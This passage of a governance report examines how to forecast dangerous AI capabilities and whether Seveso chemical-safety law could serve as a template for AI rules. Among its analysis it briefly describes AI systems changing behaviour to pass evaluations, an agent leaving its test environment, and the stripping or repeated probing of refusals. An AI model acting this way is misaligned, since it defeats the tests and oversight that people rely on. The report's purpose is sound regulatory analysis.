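Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting values, and 15 more that could not acquire induction because they had too few layers or training data that could not teach it. The component formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the run. A rule based on loss gave 50 steps' notice, so it essentially detected the change as it happened. Howe's 300-step forecast intervals were correct for all 15 models he had held back to check them, and for 19 of 20 models in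 two new set-ups.

Then he tried to break the rule by changing the training text so that the component was useful for another purpose. The component formed in all ten models that could never learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for each of them. A combination of two signals gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, also made the gap between warning and ability 2.3 times as long, so he replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion of the run.

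This single-author preprint studies models with two layers, but unlike most forecasting research, it includes runs in which the ability never arrives. The main obstacle to using its method on frontier models is that researchers must already know which component comes first. Nobody has identified such a component for the ability to find unknown flaws in an operating system.

Without such knowledge, a run's progress so far may be of little help in predicting its future. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether current language models could forecast the results of other training runs. Across all its sources, no model did better than repeating the last observed value. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rose by 27% when it received the full context of a run as well as its curve. The models also predicted gains on stretches where the curve stayed flat.

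Some of the prediction error is noise, which is easier to reduce than the rest. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that averaging a model's results over several checkpoints (versions saved during training) improved scaling-law predictions on 20 of 30 tasks.

### Behaviour too rare for a test

Suppose a finished model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 1% chance of showing it, while a million real queries would almost certainly produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the harmful answer, even if it did not do so the first time. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it to larger numbers of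 queries.

The main test used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, or 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The average miss was about fiftyfold, so the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

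Extrapolating from a sample of test questions works only if real users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. It cannot account for a new trick for getting around a model's refusals, because the sample does not include it.

Evaluators can also miss a capability when a test is too expensive to run many times. A model that succeeds at a long cyberattack one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. Ten failures therefore don't rule out an ability that an attacker who keeps trying could use.

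### Forecasts against the record

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the best score has risen fairly steadily, by 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best model of September 2026 would be expected to score about 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

That trend is fairly new. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Somebody who extended the old pace from GPT-4, which scored about 126 in March 2023, would have expected 153 or 154 by September 2026. That would have been about 13 points too low, or nearly a year of progress at the new pace.

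Scores on individual benchmarks rose much less evenly over the same months, while the index rose at its usual pace. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. The March score gave forecasters almost nothing to fit a curve to.

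Cyber abilities are closer to the dangerous kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the estimated time for this length to double had fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That raises growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI did not know whether this was a new, faster trend.

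AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. The steps certainly differ, and ten attempts is a small sample, but under these assumptions a difference of about two points per step doubles the chance of completing the attack.

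Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) forecast benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both groups' forecasts were too low, and on some tests the actual score was at the upper edge of what they had thought possible. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters did not.

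In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. That was slightly too high, as Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They also predicted 54% for models with only simple tools and little tuning, which would have been a poor guide for planning safeguards.

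Comparisons like these depend on the benchmark staying the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the data. It found that few records link a system's compute to its abilities, new versions of a benchmark do not always keep the same scale, and many observations come from a handful of sources. A steady trend in such data may partly reflect the same few organisations measuring in the same way.

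### Gains after training

A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it after training. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. That 29-point gap is more than three times the typical error of their better forecasting methods, so the choice of tools mattered more than the quality of the forecast.

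Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show a similar gap. It scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. If each attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. This helps most when the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a break-in. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the number of attempts changes the shape of the scaling curve, and that their forecasts became much less accurate with 10,000 attempts per problem. A forecast for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user with a large budget can achieve.

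Prompting can add abilities too, but tests on a small model may not reveal them. Wei and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Researchers who had tried the technique only on smaller models would have concluded that it did not work.

Further training can have a larger effect. Snell's method works because fine-tuning brings out an ability in weaker models, so somebody with a few hundred examples can also get that ability earlier than the forecast for the ordinary model suggests. Developers also keep training their models. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the previous checkpoint could not do. The model kept the same name, so anyone who tested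 only when a new model came out would have missed the change.

A forecast made before training therefore needs to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of later tuning it assumes. A forecast that covers only the bare model gives a lower limit, which becomes outdated as people learn to use the model better.

### How wrong can a forecast be?

Even an inaccurate forecast puts a model in the right tier if its error is smaller than the distance between the predicted ability and the threshold. Suppose the higher tier begins when a model completes a 30-step attack half the time, which takes about 97.7% accuracy per step. A forecast of 95% per step correctly puts the model in the lower tier even if it is 2.5 points too low, but a forecast of 97% is reliable only if its error is below 0.7 points.

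A developer can allow for forecasting error by applying safeguards before the forecast reaches the threshold. If the threshold is a score of 60% on some test and forecasts have a typical error of 8 points, safeguards would have to start at a forecast of about 47% to keep the chance of missing a dangerous model near one in twenty. With an error of 20 points, the largest in Pimpale's comparison, they would have to start at about 28%. If the forecast also assumes simple tools, and better ones could add 29 points, the 47% starting point falls to 18%. Starting that low would put so many harmless models in the higher tier that the forecast would hardly separate them from dangerous ones. These figures assume that forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, which was not true of the human forecasts of 2021 to 2023.

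If tiers are wide, a forecast can be further off and still put a model in the right tier, unless the model is near a tier's edge. Suppose the tiers begin at tasks that take a person 1, 10 and 100 hours. A model that can now do one-hour tasks would reach 2.8 or 5.9 hours after a year, depending on which of AISI's two earlier trends holds, and both are in the first tier. A model that can now do two-hour tasks would reach 5.7 or 11.7 hours, which are in different tiers.

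All of these margins require a test for the ability being forecast. Pimpale's methods need past scores, Snell's needs worked examples and Howe's needs a known warning sign. If nobody has thought of an ability, developers have no forecast to add a margin to.

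## Could AI rules count capabilities before they appear, as Seveso counts substances?

AI rules already rely on forecasts to some extent. The EU expects a provider to estimate training compute before the main run, and its Code of Practice asks companies to forecast when they will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. But neither counts a capability as present because a model could foreseeably acquire it, which is how Article 3(12) treats substances. Nobody appears to have proposed the generated-substances clause as a template for AI rules, so the comparison that follows is this report's own analysis.

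### What AI researchers have taken from chemical safety

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Seveso. A safety case is a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper recommends that AI developers write them, and names onshore petrochemical plants, nuclear power and railways among the industries whose regulators use them. According to the paper, regulators there must approve the safety case before they grant a licence to build or operate. Seveso is looser, because the authority can prohibit a site from opening but the Directive does not create a licence. The paper borrows the document that upper-tier operators must write, but does not take up the rule that decides which operators must write one.

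Koessler and colleagues included the transport and storage of hazardous materials in their review of how other industries limit risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances that treat a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter. These limits set how much risk a society will tolerate from an activity, while Seveso's thresholds determine who has duties.

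Two papers have looked for precedents for AI regulation, and neither arrived at Seveso. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan wanted industries that, like AI, could cause public harm, in some cases across borders, and chose nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Chemical plants would have qualified too, since the warehouse fire at Schweizerhalle polluted the Rhine far beyond Switzerland. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored US federal agencies on five measures, such as the expertise of their staff and how much their rules deal with uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, which the paper offers as a suggestion for case studies rather than an endorsement. The agency's accident-prevention programme has a list of substances but nothing like Seveso's clause on substances that a runaway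 process would create.

The most direct comparison with chemical law is in a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), which describes itself as a thought experiment. It discusses REACH, the EU law under which companies register the chemicals they make or import, and its principle of "no data no market". The post suggests that developers of systems such as facial recognition could likewise register their systems, test them under agreed protocols and share the cost. REACH deals with substances a company intends to sell, so it doesn't need a rule about substances an accident might create. But "no data no market" helps with one of the objections below, that a developer could avoid a duty by not testing.

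### Planned or out of control?

A training run that finishes on schedule has not gone out of control, so if the resulting model can break into browsers, that ability came from a process that worked as designed. The best fit in Article 3(12) is therefore anticipated presence, which German guidance extends to any substance a plant is designed and suited to make. A developer that trains a model to write and debug software has arguably built something suited to producing cyber abilities, whether or not it wants them.

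But an operator can anticipate a substance only if it knows what the process makes, and an emergent capability is by definition one that nobody predicted from smaller models. The closest chemical equivalent is an unwanted by-product of an ordinary batch, like the traces of dioxin in ICMESA's normal output. If such a by-product is unplanned, neither part of the Directive's definition covers it, because the test of reasonable foresight applies only to loss of control. This hardly matters in a factory, because the operator can analyse one batch and then know roughly what the next will contain. A developer usually trains a model of a given size and design only once, so the capability already exists by the time anyone can analyse the result.

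Other events look more like a loss of control, though they don't all create something new:

| Event | What changes | Closest match in Seveso |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces an ability that the developer expected | A new ability exists | Anticipated presence |
| Training produces an ability that nobody expected | A new ability exists | Neither part of Article 3(12) fits exactly |
| Somebody steals the model | An outsider has an existing ability | A leak from a storage tank |
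| Somebody retrains the model or gives it better tools | An ability appears or becomes usable | The generated-substances clause |
| An AI agent leaves its test environment | An existing ability reaches real targets | A leak from a storage tank |

Only the fourth event resembles a runaway reaction. The experiment that removed Llama 2's safety training for less than $200 restored access to blocked abilities, much as mixing acid with bleach releases chlorine that was already in the bottle. Theft doesn't make a model more capable, but it removes the protection of the developer's filters and account checks. So the AI equivalent of asking what an out-of-control process would generate is asking what the model could do for someone who had stolen it, removed its refusals and connected it to good tools. A developer can partly test this by evaluating a version of the model without its refusals.

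### One model or the whole developer?

Seveso counts all the dangerous substances at one location under one operator, while AI rules mostly count model by model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses.

Regulating developers rather than individual models has a practical advantage for capabilities that do not exist yet, because a regulator does not have to know which model will have them. A company likely to build a dangerous model within a year would already have the security staff, test procedures and reporting lines that its duties require. The rules would also cover models that the company uses only internally, just as a chemical plant has to count intermediates that it never sells. The disadvantage is that all of a covered developer's models would fall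 under the same rules, including small ones that pose no danger, unless a second rule sorted them. The generated-substances clause could serve as that second rule.

### A list of known dangers

An operator who applies the clause has to judge only whether a dangerous substance could form, and how much of it. The operator does not have to foresee a new kind of danger. Chlorine, for example, already has an entry in Annex I, with thresholds.

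AI rules could count foreseeable capabilities in the same way if they had a list of them. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas, including cyberattack, so a clause built on it could cover a coding model that turns out to be good at breaking into systems, even if the model gained that ability in a new way. A list can't cover an ability that nobody has described, because there is no test for it and no level to compare it with.

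Annex I reduces this problem with hazard categories, which cover a new chemical as soon as it receives the relevant classification. An AI rule could try to do the same by defining categories by harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk would cover any ability that could contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident, whatever form the ability took. But the chemical categories depend on standard tests, such as how much of a substance kills half of a group of laboratory animals, and a company can run them on a substance that has never hurt anyone. No equivalent test would show whether an unfamiliar ability could contribute to that many deaths. The closest is the open-ended testing in the EU's Code of Practice, which looks for unexpected abilities but has no fixed procedure for classifying them.

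### Tonnes and scores

Chlorine can be weighed, so people can agree that one site holds twice as much as another. A capability threshold is a description in words, which the developer connects to test scores. Such thresholds can still be used to set tiers, because the clause requires only a judgment of whether a model would reach a level, and developers already make that judgment for finished models. It is harder to judge how close a model is to a level.

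Part of the trouble is that guessing earns a score above zero. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%, which is already halfway to a 50% threshold. The choice of unit can also determine whether a model seems nearly at the threshold or less than halfway there. In the earlier example of a 30-step attack, a model had to get 97.7% of steps right to succeed half the time. A model that gets 95% right has 97% of the required accuracy per step, but it completes the attack only 21% of the time, which is 43% of the required success rate.

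Capability also has no equivalent of the quantity of a substance held on site. A tank of chlorine can poison people only once, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time, and a thief can copy the model without removing the original. The number of people who could misuse the model is closer to a quantity, but a regulator would know that number only after release.

### Can part-scores be added?

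The summation rule exists because a site can hold slightly less than the threshold amount of several substances and still be dangerous. An AI model could likewise fall just short of the thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Seveso might not add these together, because it keeps separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, but an AI rule could at least add results within each area.

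Adding up test scores this way gives misleading results. On one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, GPT-6 Astra reached 88% of the threshold. A model that did equally well on all four tests would have a sum of about 3.5 without reaching the threshold on any of them. The tests overlap, so the sum would partly count the same capability more than once.

Some abilities do combine, but their effects multiply rather than add. Koessler and colleagues describe dividing a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of these five stages and needs all of them, the chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 80% brings the total to 5%, and one that does so at every stage brings it to 33%, more than ten times the original figure. If one stage remains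 impossible, the total is zero however much the model helps with the others. A sum would therefore understate the danger of a model that helps at every stage and overstate the danger of one that leaves a stage impossible.

Fractions can be added safely if they share a unit of harm. Koessler and colleagues make this argument for limits on risk, which can be set in expected deaths or dollars of damage for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may correspond to different levels of risk. The paper's best example is rocket launches. American regulators used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each, but replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris alone would have failed the old rule but passes the new one.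 A launch with 25 in a million from each danger passes both, but would fail a Seveso-style sum with 30 in a million as the threshold, because three fractions of 25/30 add up to 2.5, which is more than 1. So even with a common unit, somebody has to decide how strict the total should be.

According to the paper, AI risk estimates are too unreliable to rely on that heavily. A rule could serve the same purpose as the sum, without adding anything up, by requiring an outside review of any model that comes within a set margin of the threshold in two or more areas. The margin would be arbitrary, as are several of the tonnages in Annex I.

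### The missing ceiling

The fire method can give an upper limit because smoke can contain no more fluorine than the stock did. Training has no known limit of this kind. The nearest substitute is compute. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list its advantages: developers cannot train a model without it, can estimate it beforehand, and can prove afterwards how much they used. But they also write that performance rises with compute "with occasional surprising leaps", and an upper limit on capabilities would have to rule those leaps out.

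According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers can also make a model more capable without more compute, through better data, optimisation or a new architecture. The paper warns that a compute threshold above the current frontier would cover models whose new capabilities are hard to predict.

The record could provide a rough ceiling on a model's abilities. If no model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP has ever shown an ability, a university that trains a model with 10^22 can reasonably assume that its model will not have it. But the ceiling rises as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a rule that relied on the record would need an expiry date, unlike the fluorine limit at Kölsa.

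Chemistry does not always provide a useful ceiling either. At ICMESA the upper limit on dioxin was so far above the threshold that it could not rule out exceeding it, so the answer depended on whether a runaway was foreseeable. AI developers are in that position with almost every dangerous ability. An AI version of the clause would therefore depend almost entirely on judging what is foreseeable, which is the clause's weakest element, without the calculation that often settles the matter in chemistry.

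### What the precedent offers

Since 1996, when Seveso II began to cover substances that a runaway process could generate, EU law has required companies to calculate tonnages of gases that may never form. This is a precedent for AI rules that attach duties to an ability no model has yet, though a developer might object that a law cannot do so.

The timing is useful as well, because the operator of a new establishment must submit its documents before the site starts up. If a training run counts as operation, the developer's duties would begin before the run. Article 11 also requires an operator to review its documents and inform the authority before it changes a process in a way that could significantly affect safety or move the site into another tier. Adding tools to a model, or training it further, is the same kind of change. In an example safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year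 of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for a limited amount of extra training, measured against 10% of the original compute. Once that allowance is used up, the developer has to write a new case.

The Directive's drafters also left the meaning of "reasonable to foresee" open, and expert guidance later defined it. An AI law could do the same and let a technical body revise the details as forecasting methods improve. Germany and Britain ended up with different tests, but EU countries are less likely to diverge under the AI Act, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts deciding claims for damages could treat training compute as a sign of whether the harm was foreseeable.

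Seveso's burden of proof is a limited precedent for making AI developers prove that a capability is absent. Article 5(2) of the Directive requires an operator to be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures, but this duty applies only to establishments that the Directive already covers. A company's burden of proving that it falls outside the Directive comes from KAS-43, under which an operator counts a substance unless it can reasonably exclude it. An AI law would have to state a similar burden in its text. Safety cases already presume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe, as Buhl and colleagues explain.

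### Is anything foreseeable without chemistry?

The clause suits chemistry because most reactive accidents involve hazards that somebody has already described, as the US Chemical Safety Board found. AI has little such record. Koessler and colleagues point to the lack of data from past incidents, and existing forecasting methods need a test for the ability being forecast.

Buhl and colleagues warn that future AI systems may change their behaviour to pass an evaluation, which a chemical mixture cannot do. A reassuring result may therefore be weaker evidence than it would be from a calorimeter. Poor insulation can also distort a calorimeter's readings, but a chemist can correct for it.

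Developers can foresee some capabilities from other developers' results, as ICMESA could have learned from runaway reactions at other plants. Once one laboratory's model can find unknown flaws in an operating system, every developer that trains a comparable model should expect it to be able to do the same. A foresight rule would therefore work worst for the first company to reach a capability, and best for the second company and for anyone planning to publish a model that others can copy and modify.

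### Arguing out of a tier

Under Germany's KAS-43, an operator does not have to count a generated substance if two independent engineered safeguards would stop it from forming. An AI model's refusals of dangerous requests and a filter on its output would not meet this test, because they restrict the use of an ability without stopping it from forming. Removing virology papers from the training data would be a closer equivalent, but the developer would still have to show that the model could not work out the missing knowledge from related material.

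Model safeguards also differ from interlocks because people deliberately try to defeat them. Interlocks mostly face random faults, which rarely disable two independent devices at once. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals can try variations until the filter also misses one, so the two failures are not independent. Buhl and colleagues note that safeguards of this kind have so far been easy to circumvent.

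Their paper separates "inability" arguments, that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, from "control" arguments, that other measures would prevent the harm. An AI clause could use this distinction as a workable boundary. Inability could keep a model out of a tier, while control measures would count only later, when a regulator checks whether the developer has met that tier's duties. Seveso already treats stored chemicals this way, since ten tonnes of chlorine puts a site in the lower tier however good its valves are.

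### Does the test reward ignorance?

A company that never studies an ability can say it had no reason to expect that ability. The standard of reasonable foresight rules out this excuse in principle, but a regulator needs evidence to apply the standard, and the company that trained the model holds most of that evidence.

Companies may also look for a capability and then report the answer that suits them. Koessler and colleagues raise this concern about limits on risk, where a low estimate lets a project go ahead and uncertainty can make that estimate look plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require more assessors from outside the company. They also suggest giving each assessor only one step of a scenario to estimate, which makes it harder for any of them to skew the overall estimate.

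A duty to test deals with the problem more directly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supports a two-stage system in which regulators would monitor and test every model above a compute threshold, and restrict models only if the results justify it. REACH's "no data no market" also works as a duty to test, since a company that does not test cannot sell. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), compute already triggers notification and evaluation in the EU system, and capability tiers then sort the models further.

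Not everyone accepts compute in this role. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports expert responses to 98 statements and the results of a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but were divided on what compute thresholds should do.

Testing finds abilities that a model already has or is beginning to have, so it cannot by itself give the early warning that makes the Seveso clause attractive. For that, the law would have to presume that a model above a certain size will reach the next level of capability unless its developer can show otherwise. A developer with no evidence either way would then have to count the danger because it could not rule it out, as a KAS-43 operator must when it has no data on a reaction.

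### A model clause

Putting these pieces together gives something like the following. It is an illustration, not a quotation from any law or published proposal:

> A model counts as having a listed capability at a given level if tests show it, if the developer expects it, or if it is reasonable to foresee that the model may reach that level during planned training, or after theft or modification. If training uses more than a set amount of compute, the next level above the highest reached by the developer's existing models counts as foreseeable. This does not apply if the developer shows, through independently checked forecasts and regular tests during training, that the model will stay below that level by a stated margin. Limits on how people can use a capability are not evidence that the model lacks it.

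The first sentence covers both parts of Article 3(12) and fills the gap between them by also counting capabilities that can be foreseen from a training run that goes to plan. The second reverses the burden of proof. It presumes only that a model will reach the next level, because presuming that every large model will reach the highest would put them all in one class. The third rules out the two-safeguards argument.

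Suppose the listed capability is completing cyberattacks without human help, and its three levels start at tasks that would take a skilled person 1, 10 and 100 hours.

### A model on the trend

A developer's best model can complete six-hour tasks, which puts it in the first level. The developer plans a larger model that will be ready nine months later. By early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated two trends, in which the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months or every 4.7 months. The new model should manage tasks of about 13 hours on the slower trend and about 23 hours on the faster one, and either would put it in the second level.

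The first sentence of the clause is enough here, because the ability is foreseeable from public data. The developer would have to prepare for the second level before the run starts, including stricter security for the model and a notification to the regulator. If tests showed that the finished model could manage only eight hours, it would return to the first level, and the developer would have paid for some months of unnecessary security. A factory with a permit for 12 tonnes of chlorine accepts a similar cost in a year when it makes something else.

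### A model that jumps

Suppose the best existing model can complete only two-hour tasks. The two trends predict about four and eight hours for the new model, so both forecasts put it in the first level, but it turns out to complete 30-hour tasks. Two real models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of the institute's trends in 2026.

With a plain foresight test, the developer would have misclassified the model in good faith. Employees might use it for weeks with first-level safeguards before anyone ran the tests that revealed the jump. The presumption gives a better result. If the stated margin is a factor of three, the developer has to show that three times its forecast is still under 10 hours. Tripling four hours gives 12 and tripling eight gives 24, so the developer cannot show this, and the model is in the second level from the start.

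That protection makes the rule much less precise. On the faster trend, with the same nine months and margin, the presumption would stand for any developer whose best model already manages tasks of about 53 minutes. Almost every developer in the first level would have to act as if it were in the second. A smaller margin would sort the models better but catch fewer jumps.

A bigger jump would also defeat the presumption. If the new model could complete 150-hour tasks, it would have skipped the second level, and the safeguards would be too weak until a test during the run showed it. How long that takes depends on the testing schedule. In a run of 100 days at constant speed, a developer that tests each time compute has doubled would test on days 25, 50 and 100, so an ability that appeared on day 51 could go unnoticed for seven weeks. Testing each time compute has quadrupled, as Anthropic planned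 in 2023, would leave 75 days between the last two tests. Testing every ten days would shorten the gap, but the developer would have to interrupt the run or test copies of the model alongside it.

After such a discovery, the Directive's deadlines would be too slow, since they can give an operator two years to write a safety report. At the rates the institute measured, the length of attack that models can complete grows by a factor of 8 to 35 in two years. An AI clause would have to require the developer to secure the model at once and to stop the run until the model is secure.
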